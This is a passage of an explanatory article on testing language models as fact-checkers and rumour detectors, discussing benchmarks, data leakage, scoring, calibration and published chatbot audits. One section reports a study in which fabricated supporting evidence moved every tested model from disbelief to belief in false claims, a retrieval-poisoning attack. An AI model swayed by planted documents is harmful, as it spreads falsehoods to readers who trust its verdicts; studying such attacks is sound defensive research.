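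The meaning of this increase depends on the summaries, each of which GPT-3.5 had written from a PolitiFact article and ended with PolitiFact's verdict. Because the database covered the test claims, the six summaries in the prompt included the matching one for 98% of them. For example, a model judging the collection's claim that all of McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's land would almost certainly receive a summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim, ending with the verdict "False". To score a point, the model only had to identify the matching summary and copy its verdict. Even a wrong verdict would score, because PolitiFact supplied both the evidence and the answer key.

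DeVerna and colleagues included the verdicts to help the models follow the reasoning behind them. They ran no test with the verdicts removed, so the gain from the evidence itself is unknown. Their result shows that most models can match a claim to an existing fact-check and use it. But Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 even when given the verdicts, and DeepSeek-V3 was right on only 85% of the claims, although it had the matching summary for 98%. DeepSeek-V3's precision was 0.97 and its recall 0.84, which suggests that most of its misses were abstentions.

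Web search could also give a model the answer. GPT-4o with search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, so some of the rise in its score from 0.26 to 0.76 came from finding the published verdict. The Gemini models rarely cited anything, and search slightly lowered their scores. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with summaries alone but 0.81 with summaries and web search, perhaps because the search results distracted it from the summary that contained the answer. The GPT models mostly cited sources with high reliability ratings. These sources also had left-leaning audiences, which could reduce some readers' trust in the verdicts even when the verdicts are right.

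The study did not test breaking news. A database of past fact-checks is useful when an old rumour comes back, as many do, but it has nothing on an event from an hour ago. It may also hold a fact-check debunking a rumour that a bridge had closed after an earthquake. If the bridge does close after the next earthquake, that fact-check will match the new claim almost perfectly, and the model could reject a true report. A dated summary and a rule about changed circumstances would reduce that risk. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* adds that such a database has to cover many subjects, update continuously and handle conflicting or incomplete evidence.

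### Where the process goes wrong

A wrong verdict can come from a badly split claim, a missing document or a mistake in the final judgement. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these stages with FactArena, a benchmark presented in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. Sixteen models from 2024 and 2025 split claims into subclaims, listed evidence with the help of a Google result, and gave a verdict of "support" or "refute" with reasons. The 400 starting claims came from two datasets based on Wikipedia.

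Four of the models acted as judges, comparing the work of two models at a time but never judging their own. The results were converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins in eleven comparisons. OpenAI's o3 came first at every stage. The models differed more in handling evidence, where the gap between best and worst was 507 points, than in splitting claims, where it was 289. These ratings only rank the models against one another, so if all 16 were equally bad at splitting claims, their ratings at that stage would be close together.

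The evidence stage is also a weak test of how well the models can search. The only web material each model received was the title and snippet of the top Google result for the whole claim. The prompt then asked for facts that would help verify the claim, so a model could answer from memory and treat its answers as evidence at the next stage.

In one of the paper's examples, an early mistake led to the correct verdict. The claim was that Peter Schmeichel had twice won an award as the world's best goalkeeper, but that debates persisted over whether those years were the peak of his career, given his later achievements and his family's legacy. o3 added facts about Manchester United's 1999 season, found everything consistent and accepted the claim. GPT-4o rejected it, which matched the label, and the judge preferred its answer. But GPT-4o rejected the claim for lack of evidence about family ties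 and career choices in sport, a point it had wrongly introduced in the first stage, when it split up the claim.

The overall ranking also differs from the ranking by accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 66.5%, but came fourth overall. DeepSeek-R1 came second with an accuracy of 55.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Lin, Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy measures only part of a model's fact-checking ability. But the judges may have rewarded full, well-organised answers that gave the wrong verdict. Their joint vote agreed with human experts on 75% of 100 sampled comparisons, so they could have made this mistake often.

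The researchers also had o4-mini reverse the meaning of the 85 claims that every model had judged correctly. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Models that understood the facts behind the original claims should have found most of the reversed ones easy, and the researchers suggest that leakage may have helped with the originals. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected claims with perfect scores and automatic reversal can produce ambiguous or mislabelled claims. The size of the drop is still a good reason to test a model on both a claim and its opposite.

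### Misleading evidence

Retrieval lets anyone who can publish a web page influence the verdict. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of false evidence that is hard to disprove. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, false claims with and without fabricated supporting evidence, for 4,800 cases in all. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

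The evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so the ratings themselves are more useful. This table covers the subtlest claims, and its last two columns show the effect of the proposed remedy, a warning written by another model.

| Model | Claim only | With false evidence | With a warning from GPT-4.1 | With a warning from Qwen2.5-72B |
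|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo (reasoning) | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.45 |

Every model's average rating moved from disbelief to belief. A single piece of evidence raised GPT-5's belief rating by 85%. Reasoning raised Qwen-turbo's belief ratings by 23% compared with answering directly. Wan and colleagues suggest that such models put more weight on the coherence of the supplied material than on its agreement with their existing knowledge.

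It isn't obvious that the models should have rejected the fabricated evidence. They had no means of checking it, and human experts also judged 89.5% of it to be credible. Trusting a plausible quotation from an engineer isn't bad reasoning, even if the engineer turns out to be invented. GPT-5 started out more sceptical than GPT-3.5 but ended up almost as convinced. The experiment shows that a verdict is only as reliable as the documents behind it, and that using a more capable model doesn't make up for bad documents.

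The remedy is to have a separate model read the evidence first and describe what the evidence appears designed to make the reader believe and how, for example by selective quotation. This description then goes into the prompt before the evidence, as a warning. The warnings lowered belief by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved, but belief stayed higher than with no evidence. GPT-4.1, which had also written the false evidence, produced the most effective warnings. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B lowered belief by only 11% on average, which is probably closer to what a newsroom could expect against an unknown source.

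The bigger limitation is that every claim in the test was false, so a warning that made models doubt everything would have scored just as well. Such a warning could also apply to the council's honest traffic notice, which is "designed" to make readers believe that the bridge is open. Before using these warnings, a researcher would need to test them on true claims with genuine evidence. Where possible, it's safer to trace a statement to its origin, for example by checking the council's own website for a notice quoted on another page.

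### Two tests of chatbots in August 2026

Chatbots with web search do all of these steps where the user can't see them. Two organisations published tests of such chatbots in August 2026 and reached quite different conclusions.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each narrative: a neutral one, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. In mid-July, NewsGuard put these 30 questions by hand to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and collected 180 answers.

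NPR counted an answer as a debunking if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was "muddled", and one that did none was a complete failure. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

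Meta AI gave one muddled answer when asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and only mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A program searching the answer for signs of doubt would find some, but a hurried reader might come away believing the story.

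NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only the worst failures, where nothing challenged the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often. A search engine passed if at least one relevant link on its first page did more than repeat the story uncritically, whether or not anyone would click on it. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Bing's, when they appeared, mostly failed to debunk them.

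A year before the three-quarters result, an audit in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. The company blamed web search, because chatbots that used to decline questions about recent news had begun to answer them from unreliable pages. The audit covered ten tools, three kinds of prompt, and subjects from health to company news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), so comparing it with the later result can't show how much chatbots have improved.

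Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a much more negative account in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

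| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 state-backed falsehoods | Whatever its reporters were checking |
| When asked | Mid-July, up to seven months after the claim appeared | Just before and after Full Fact's own article |
| Wording | Neutral and leading | Neutral |
| Access | Six chatbots, by hand | Developer interface (API): three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 |
| Result | About three-quarters debunked | 39 major errors, out of an unstated total |

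Full Fact's and NPR's results don't contradict each other, because Full Fact's 39 errors could come from 50 questions or 500. The figure matches the number of entries in Full Fact's published list, and many entries cover several models, so it isn't a count of wrong answers. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers by individual models, with Grok in 23 of the entries and ChatGPT in nine. NPR's fraction has a clear total, but it rests on only 15 stories, all of them false, so a chatbot that challenged every premise would have scored perfectly.

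Timing probably explains much of the difference in tone. By July, fact-checkers and reporters had had time to respond to most of the narratives in NPR's test. Full Fact asked its first questions before it had published its own correction, when a search might find little besides the rumour. Morgan Wack, a researcher who spoke to NPR, has found that chatbots make more mistakes when there are few reliable sources and many questionable ones. Full Fact's second round also supports this explanation. It lists only six errors after publication, and several models that had changed their answers cited the new fact-check. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and Grok corrected an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

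The kind of claim matters as well. Of Full Fact's 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or video. The chatbots often received a link to a social media post instead of the image itself, and OpenAI objected that this affected the results. NPR's questions could be answered from text, so its test is closer to the task of judging written rumours. Full Fact's test is a reason for caution with posts whose claim depends on an attached photograph.

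Google and OpenAI complained that the developer interface differs from the products most people use, and Google added that Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models. The newest Gemini model tested, 3.1 Pro, appears in seven of the 33 entries. Google also reported that when it retried the same claims on its website, the site consistently debunked them. Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest can't show what the website would have answered on the day the rumours appeared.

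A newsroom could combine the two designs to find out whether to trust a chatbot on breaking stories. It would log every question as well as the errors, include claims that turn out to be true, and test the product its reporters use. It would ask each question twice, once when the rumour appears and once after the first reliable report. In the first round, "nobody has confirmed this yet" should count as a correct answer. It would be the best available answer about the Northgate bridge at 15:10.

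## Scoring the verdicts fairly

A test that accepts only "true" or "false" counts "nobody has confirmed this yet" as an error. Choices like this can move a score as much as a change of model. A fair test of rumour verdicts goes roughly as follows:

1. Write down the question and the moment it refers to, and use labels that answer it. PHEME's "rumour" label can't score a prompt that asks whether a claim is false.
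2. Settle the prompt's wording and demonstrations on one set of posts, then score it on later posts about other events.
3. Report counts for each label, including how many rumours the model missed and how many non-rumours it flagged.
4. Score some trivial programs too, such as one that always answers "non-rumour".
5. Have at least two people label a sample using the same information as the model, and report how often they agree.
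6. Record the model's version and the date its training data ends.

### A basic prompt on five news events

*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, from February 2026, proposes LLM-VN, which combines a language model with a trained graph network. It also reports how DeepSeek-V3 did alone, with a basic prompt. On the Charlie Hebdo posts in PHEME, the model caught 15.54% of the rumours and recognised 83.20% of the non-rumours. Zubiaga and colleagues count 458 rumours and 1,621 non-rumours for this event, which gives approximately these numbers of posts:

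| | Flagged as rumour | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 71 | 387 | 458 |
| Non-rumours | 272 | 1,349 | 1,621 |
| All posts | 343 | 1,736 | 2,079 |

Accuracy is 68%, while always answering "non-rumour" would give 78%. Only 21% of the 343 flagged posts were rumours, which is slightly worse than the 22% expected if the posts had been drawn at random.

Of the five events, the verdicts scored worst on Charlie Hebdo. In the next table, "constant answer" means always giving the event's more common label, which is "rumour" for Germanwings and Ottawa.

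| Event | Rumours caught | Non-rumours recognised | Accuracy | Constant answer | Flags that were rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 15.54% | 83.20% | 68% | 78% | 21% |
| Ferguson | 41.55% | 89.76% | 78% | 75% | 57% |
| Germanwings | 23.11% | 91.77% | 57% | 51% | 74% |
| Ottawa | 16.81% | 87.62% | 50% | 53% | 60% |
| Sydney | 33.14% | 78.25% | 59% | 57% | 53% |

DeepSeek-V3 did better on Ferguson than on the Germanwings crash. On Ferguson, 57% of the posts it flagged were rumours, compared with 25% of all posts. Its flags were right most often on Germanwings, but half of all posts about that crash were rumours.

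Zubiaga and colleagues tested their classifiers on the same 5,802 posts in 2016, training on four events and testing on the fifth. Their published rates, combined over all five events, can be compared with those of both language models. Precision, recall and F1 are for the rumour label.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "non-rumour" | 66% | – | 0 | 0 |
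| Always "rumour" | 34% | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3, basic prompt | 65% | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-Plus, basic prompt | 48% | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Naive Bayes (2016) | 36% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Conditional random field (2016) | 75% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

DeepSeek-V3 has higher accuracy than Qwen-Plus but a lower F1, and on each measure, always giving the same verdict does about as well as the better model. Flagging every post would also have beaten every 2016 classifier that judged posts one at a time. The conditional random field, which used its own verdicts on earlier posts about the same event, did clearly better than any constant verdict.

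Papers should also state which label a score describes. The LLM-VN paper reports a precision of 0.943, a recall of 0.967 and an accuracy of 0.923 for its full method on Charlie Hebdo, without naming the label. If the precision and recall described the rumours, which make up 22% of the posts, accuracy would be about 98%. They fit the non-rumours much better. In that case, the method's F1 of 0.955 is less impressive, because always answering "non-rumour" gives an F1 of 0.88 for that label.

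### When rumours are rare

About a third of these PHEME posts are rumours because of how the team collected them. The journalists picked events likely to produce rumours, and the researchers kept only tweets with at least 100 retweets. Rumours probably make up a far smaller share of an ordinary feed.

Suppose that 2% of a feed consists of rumours, and that a hypothetical classifier has a recall of 85% and a specificity of 85%, meaning that it recognises 85% of the non-rumours. Out of 10,000 posts, 200 are rumours, and the classifier catches 170 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 9,800 posts, which is 1,470 false alarms. Only 170 of its 1,640 flags are right, a precision of 10.4%. In general, if *p* is the share of rumours,

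precision = recall × p / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

| Share of rumours | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 22% (Charlie Hebdo) | 62% | 85% |
| 2% | 10% | 85% |

The classifier would need a specificity of about 98.3% for half of its flags to be right at 2% prevalence. A moderator who reads every flag might accept checking ten posts to find one rumour, but a platform that labels posts automatically could not accept that many false flags.

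Precision and F1 from a balanced test set don't carry over to a real feed. Recall and specificity carry over better, though not perfectly. Many posts in a real feed are holiday photographs and jokes, which may be easier for a model to dismiss than news reports, so specificity could be higher there. Measuring it requires labelling a random sample of the feed.

### Splitting by date and event

A trained classifier can score well by recognising stories from its training data. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared a random split of posts into training and test sets with a chronological split, which trained on the oldest posts and tested on the newest. The table gives macro-F1 for BERT, a small language model fine-tuned to separate rumours from non-rumours, and shows how many test posts differed from some training post by only two or three words.

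| Dataset | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, date split | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, date split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 31% | 7% |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | 14% | 4% |

In one random split of Twitter15, six versions of a tweet about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker were in the training set and four were in the test set. BERT got all four right. Splitting the data by date instead of at random lowers BERT's accuracy from 92% to 57%. Near-copies explain only a small part of that drop, because without them its accuracy on the random test would still be 89%. The rest may arise because posts can share a story without sharing its wording, and because the topics of rumours change over time.

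In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from different periods, so Mu and colleagues had to split each label by date separately. A language model that can date a post from its contents could therefore use the date to predict its label without judging the claim.

PHEME can also be split by event. When the researchers held out each event in turn, BERT's macro-F1 was 70.7, a little lower than with the date split. In their later study of static datasets, Mu and colleagues also reversed the date split, training on the newest rumours and testing on the oldest. If scores fall in both directions, the drop is probably not just because the newest posts are harder to judge.

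A user who picks a prompt's wording or demonstrations by their results on the test posts will inflate the score, even though the model doesn't train on the dataset. The score for the best of Li's 248 sets of label words is inflated in this way.

### Leakage and labels that expire

A date split controls which posts the researcher shows the model, but not what its training data contains. The PHEME events took place in 2014 and 2015, before current models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data ends), so that data probably includes how the stories ended. A filter like LeRuD's catches only the most obvious cases of this.

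Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested Qwen3-14B for memorised outcomes by having it judge 2,554 fact-checked claims without evidence, first as written and then with people, places, dates and other names masked. For the claim that Kanye West was running for US president in 2020, masking lowered the model's probability that the claim was true from 1.00 to 0.00. Accuracy over all the claims barely changed, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but recall for true claims fell from 0.42 to 0.13, while recall for false ones rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Because two-thirds of the claims were false, the smaller rise offset most of the larger fall.

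Masking also removes information that anyone would need to check a claim. To allow for this, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. Its recall for true claims rose instead, from 0.39 to 0.69. But GPT-2-XL is a poor comparison because, even with the names visible, it was right less often than a program that always answers "false". Memory probably explains much of Qwen3-14B's drop, but the experiment can't show how much.

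Later knowledge can also enter through the evidence. In a second experiment, Qwen3-14B was right on 78.2% of claims when it saw only evidence dated no later than the claim, and on 84.4% when it saw everything in the dataset. But for 54% of the claims, the researchers found no evidence from before the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the first condition. For the rest, later evidence added 3.1 points. Even that may overstate the effect of hindsight, because the first condition also left out pages the researchers couldn't date. On another dataset, where little of the evidence was newer than the claim, the effect was negligible.

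Hindsight usually helps a model judge veracity, but it can hurt rumour detection, because it is hard to keep information from after the post out of the model's verdict. This may have affected the verdict on the tweet about ten deaths at Charlie Hebdo.

Labels can also go out of date. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts repeating it. It allowed them again on 27 May 2021, because the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory was getting serious attention. If a dataset still labels the claim "false", a model that answers "unverified" would be scored as wrong. Each label therefore needs a date, and researchers should recheck old labels before reusing them.

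### Testing on claims newer than the model

Claims made after a model's knowledge cutoff can still rest on older facts. The 901 claims in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* date from the last quarter of 2025, after GPT-5.2's August 2025 cutoff. Across the six models, 17% to 29% of the claims were still potentially contaminated, meaning that the model could produce much of the professional fact-check's evidence from memory.

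All six models then checked the claims with web search, and all did better on the contaminated ones. The difference ranged from 2.2 to 11.3 points of macro-F1, though it was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the difference may be due to contaminated claims being easier to judge, rather than to memory. One such claim was that Barron Trump would run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject this because he will be too young, and it is also easier to check with a search engine than a claim about that morning's news.

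Finally, the researchers kept only the 154 claims that were uncontaminated for every model. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 63.6%. Always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate, at 68.2%, because 105 of the claims were false. But that strategy would have a macro-F1 of only 0.27, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.56, so the models could identify some of the true and unsettled claims.

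The safest way to test the model is to collect its verdicts before anyone knows the answers. A researcher samples posts as they appear, runs the model the same day, and saves the prompt, the evidence and the verdict. Some weeks later, annotators record whether anyone had confirmed the claim when the user posted it, and whether it proved true. The model can't have memorised the outcome or seen later evidence. However, collecting enough rumours may take months.

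A test on older posts should use only posts published after the model's training cutoff, and a saved set of dated evidence instead of live search. Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 study in which search engines returned newer pages even with a date filter switched on. If a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, the model's release date is a safer limit than a guessed cutoff.

### The "unverified" label

"True" and "false" describe the claim, while "unverified" describes what people know about it at a given time. The right label for the bridge closure is "unverified" at 15:10 and "false" once the council denies it, so a test that leaves out the time has no single right answer.

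*LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that using ChatGPT improved results for true and false rumours but worsened them for unverified rumours and non-rumours. ChatGPT wrote explanations of the replies' stance, and a trained network used these to predict the stance labels and the verdict. The table gives F1 for each label on tweets from RumourEval, with some added non-rumours. JSDRV is an earlier method that also uses language models.

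| Label | Similar network without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT's explanations | JSDRV | ChatGPT asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.678 |
| False | 0.761 | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.301 |
| Unverified | 0.738 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.403 |
| Non-rumour | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.787 | 0.478 |

The evidence that the explanations harm performance on unverified rumours is weak. The reported loss appears only in the comparison with JSDRV. It is 1.2 points, which could come from one or two verdicts because the test has roughly 70 unverified claims. Compared with the similar network, F1 for unverified rumours rose by 7 points on this test set but fell by 6.5 on a second, from 0.836 to 0.771.

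In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, ChatGPT described people who were asking for evidence as supporting the claim. Such requests are often a sign that nobody has confirmed a story.

The table also shows why overall scores should be reported with the counts used to calculate them. The paper reports an overall micro-F1 of 0.756 for ChatGPT when asked directly. When each claim has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy and can't be higher than the best label's F1, which is 0.678 here. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers used a different definition.

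Scores for "unverified" also depend on how readily a model gives that verdict. GPT-4's accuracy on RumourEval fell by almost half when Shehata and colleagues added "unverified" as an option. A useful report would give both the share of claims that the model judged true or false and its accuracy on those claims. A model that judges 40 out of 100 claims true or false and gets 36 right is 90% accurate on 40% of the claims. An editor may prefer that to 70% accuracy on all of them.

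### Comparing the model with people

If annotators often disagree, a model can't be expected to match their labels perfectly. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Yang and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.725 on the stance of Twitter replies. Most replies were comments, which made chance agreement high, so this kappa corresponds to agreement on roughly 85% of replies. A model that matched 95% of those labels would be suspicious, because it would agree with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other. Human scores on veracity can be even lower. A selected panel scored 70.1% on MuMiN.

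*Beyond the "Truth"* (Casanova and Alvarez, January 2026) used a language model to label election rumours on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Its dataset contains almost 15 million posts, mostly from the months around the 2024 US election. A trained classifier and keyword filters passed about 6.8% of the posts to GPT-4o mini, which compared each one with a list of known election rumours. A second prompt then asked the model whether it was certain. The study counts a post as a rumour only if it directly contradicts established facts, so "rumour" here means a false claim.

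To check the labels, one trained annotator read 250 posts that the system had flagged and 250 that it hadn't, in random order. The annotator agreed with 223 of the flags, rejected 27 and found no rumours among the unflagged posts. Casanova and Alvarez report an accuracy of 94.6%, a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 10.8%.

The last figure, 10.8%, is really the share of flags that were wrong (27 out of 250). If the system had wrongly flagged 10.8% of all non-rumours, only about 6% of its flags would have been right, because rumours made up 0.66% of the posts. The researchers sampled the flags directly, so their precision of 89.2% applies to the whole dataset without correction for how rare rumours are.

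The perfect recall is much less certain. None of the 250 unflagged posts checked was a rumour, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Among nearly 15 million posts, that would mean about 176,000 missed rumours, twice as many as the system correctly flagged, so recall could be as low as 33%.

Misses are most likely among posts that passed the early filters but that GPT-4o mini then rejected. Only about 15 of the 250 unflagged posts in the sample would have come from that group. Checking several hundred posts from the group, along with a separate sample of those the filters removed, would give a much firmer estimate of recall.

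The study also had only one annotator, so it can't show whether annotators would agree on the borderline cases. Most of the false alarms were vague claims about weak election systems, such as a post saying that Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, knew that results could be "manipulated at will". The annotator read this as speculation, but another might have called it a false claim about voting software, which would have raised the model's precision.

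## Testing whether the verdict is stable and the confidence deserved

Before their system counted a post as a rumour, Casanova and Alvarez had GPT-4o mini answer a second prompt about whether its verdict was certain. This check helps only if repeated runs produce the same verdict and the verdicts marked certain are correct more often than the others, both of which researchers can measure.

A verdict can change between runs, between wordings, between models and between dates. Each has a simple test.

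| What changes | Test |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the run | Send the same prompt five times |
| The wording | Write three prompts with the same meaning and send each one |
| The model | Send the same prompt and evidence to several models on one day |
| The date | Send a saved prompt every week, once with saved evidence and once with live search |

The simplest result to report is how often two verdicts on the same post differ. It's best to start with repeated runs, because their random variation also affects the other tests. If two identical runs disagree on 8% of posts and two runs with different wording disagree on 9%, the change in wording has made hardly any difference.

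The right label for a rumour can change as news arrives, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake. Rerunning the model on saved evidence helps to explain the change. If the verdict changes only with live search, new evidence is the likely cause. If it also changes with the saved evidence, by more than the usual variation between runs, the developer has probably updated the model.

### What a majority vote can add

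Self-consistency means asking the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, is right with probability 0.7 on every claim, and makes its errors independently from run to run. A majority of five is right if at least three runs are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Voting would therefore raise accuracy from 70% to about 84%. But errors are rarely independent across runs of one model, because the runs share the same training and gaps in knowledge. If the model is always wrong on the same 30% of claims, all five runs return the same wrong verdicts and voting doesn't improve accuracy. The middle row of the next table shows an intermediate case, where the model is right 90% of the time on six claims in ten and 40% of the time on the rest.

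| How the errors fall | One run | Majority of five | Accuracy when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on every claim | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| Mostly on the harder claims | 70% | 72% | 92% |
| Always on the same claims | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle case, voting helps on the easy claims but lowers accuracy on the hard ones from 40% to 32%. In the last case, the model never contradicts itself, yet nearly a third of its verdicts are wrong. Agreement between runs therefore shows that a verdict is stable, but it is not evidence that the verdict is true. Only labelled posts can show whether this model's stable verdicts are right more often than its unstable ones, and the answer may differ by language.

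*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses repeated votes to decide whether to trust a retrieved document. The model judges the claim several times without the document and several times with it, and a program compares the entropy of the two sets of votes. A document that turns a three-to-two split (0.97 bits) into a unanimous vote (0 bits) counts as useful.

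The method doesn't assess whether the document is credible. This is a serious weakness for judging rumours, though the paper presents it as an advantage. A forged council notice could make the votes unanimous just as a real one could, and in Wan and colleagues' experiment, fabricated evidence moved every model from rejecting a claim to accepting it.

### Nine models, four wordings

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested how wording affects accuracy and confidence. They gave nine models 5,000 claims in 47 languages, each already judged by one of 174 fact-checking organisations. They kept only claims rated plainly true (2,033) or plainly false (2,967). Leaving out the half-true claims that fact-checkers often face probably made the task easier. The models had no web search.

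Three prompts imitated an ordinary user. They gave the claim in its own language and added "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?". The fourth, in English, listed ten things to consider, allowed the answer "Other", and told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and choose "True" or "False" only when absolutely certain. For the first three prompts, two annotators read every answer and marked it as true, false or other. They marked any answer hedged with a word like "probably" as other.

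The researchers measured confidence by the share of definite verdicts, which they call the certainty rate. The table gives it as a percentage, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | "True?" | "False?" | "True or false?" | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 68 | 76 | 88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 74 | 88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52 | 52 | 61 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 40 | 67 | 98 |
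| Mixtral 8x7B | 51 | 46 | 49 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 50 | 61 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 37 | 31 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 44 | 42 | 38 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | – | – | – | 72 |

Smaller models tended to be more confident and less accurate. Llama 2 7B gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims, but only around 60% of its definite verdicts were right. Always answering "false" would have been right for 59% of all claims. GPT-4o's definite verdicts were up to 89% accurate, but it gave far fewer of them. Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability.

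The comparison holds better for some prompt wordings than for others. Mistral 7B gave fewer definite verdicts than GPT-4o when asked "Is this false?", but under the fact-checker prompt it gave one for 98% of claims, despite being told to do so only when absolutely certain. GPT-3.5 gave definite verdicts for 61% of claims when asked "Is this true or false?" but only 37% under the fact-checker prompt. A model's certainty rate therefore partly reflects how it responds to instructions, and perhaps how much its developer trained it to hedge, as well as any estimate of its own knowledge.

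The fact-checker prompt gave every model its highest accuracy on definite verdicts. With it, o1-preview was right on 84% of the claims it judged, with roughly 3,030 correct verdicts and 580 wrong ones. GPT-4o gave about 1,710 correct verdicts and 210 wrong ones. An editor might prefer o1-preview for help with a long queue, or GPT-4o if false accusations are the main worry. The researchers also report "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts every abstention as a success, so a model that never gave a verdict would score 100%. On this measure o1-preview scored 88%.

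At November 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview, $2.22 with GPT-4o and less than 10 cents with the smallest models. Running GPT-4o five times per claim would have cost about an eighth as much as running o1-preview once.

Qazi and colleagues then repeated the fact-checker prompt on 2,112 claims published after November 2023, later than any of the models' training cutoffs. They compared the results with those on 2,424 claims from before September 2021. Accuracy on definite verdicts fell on the newer claims, though the overall pattern across large and small models stayed the same. Smaller models abstained more often on the newer claims, which improved their abstention-friendly accuracy, while larger models got worse on both measures.

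Memory may explain part of the fall, but the share of false claims also dropped, from 57% in the older set to 50% in the newer one. A model that tends to answer "false" would lose accuracy from this change alone.

The models also did somewhat worse on claims that were not in English or were about poorer countries. Accuracy on definite verdicts was up to 4.3% lower for Portuguese and Hindi claims than for English ones. On claims about the Global South, accuracy fell by 6% to 12% for five of the models, including o1-preview. The larger models mostly responded by giving fewer definite verdicts, a decline of 22% to 28%.

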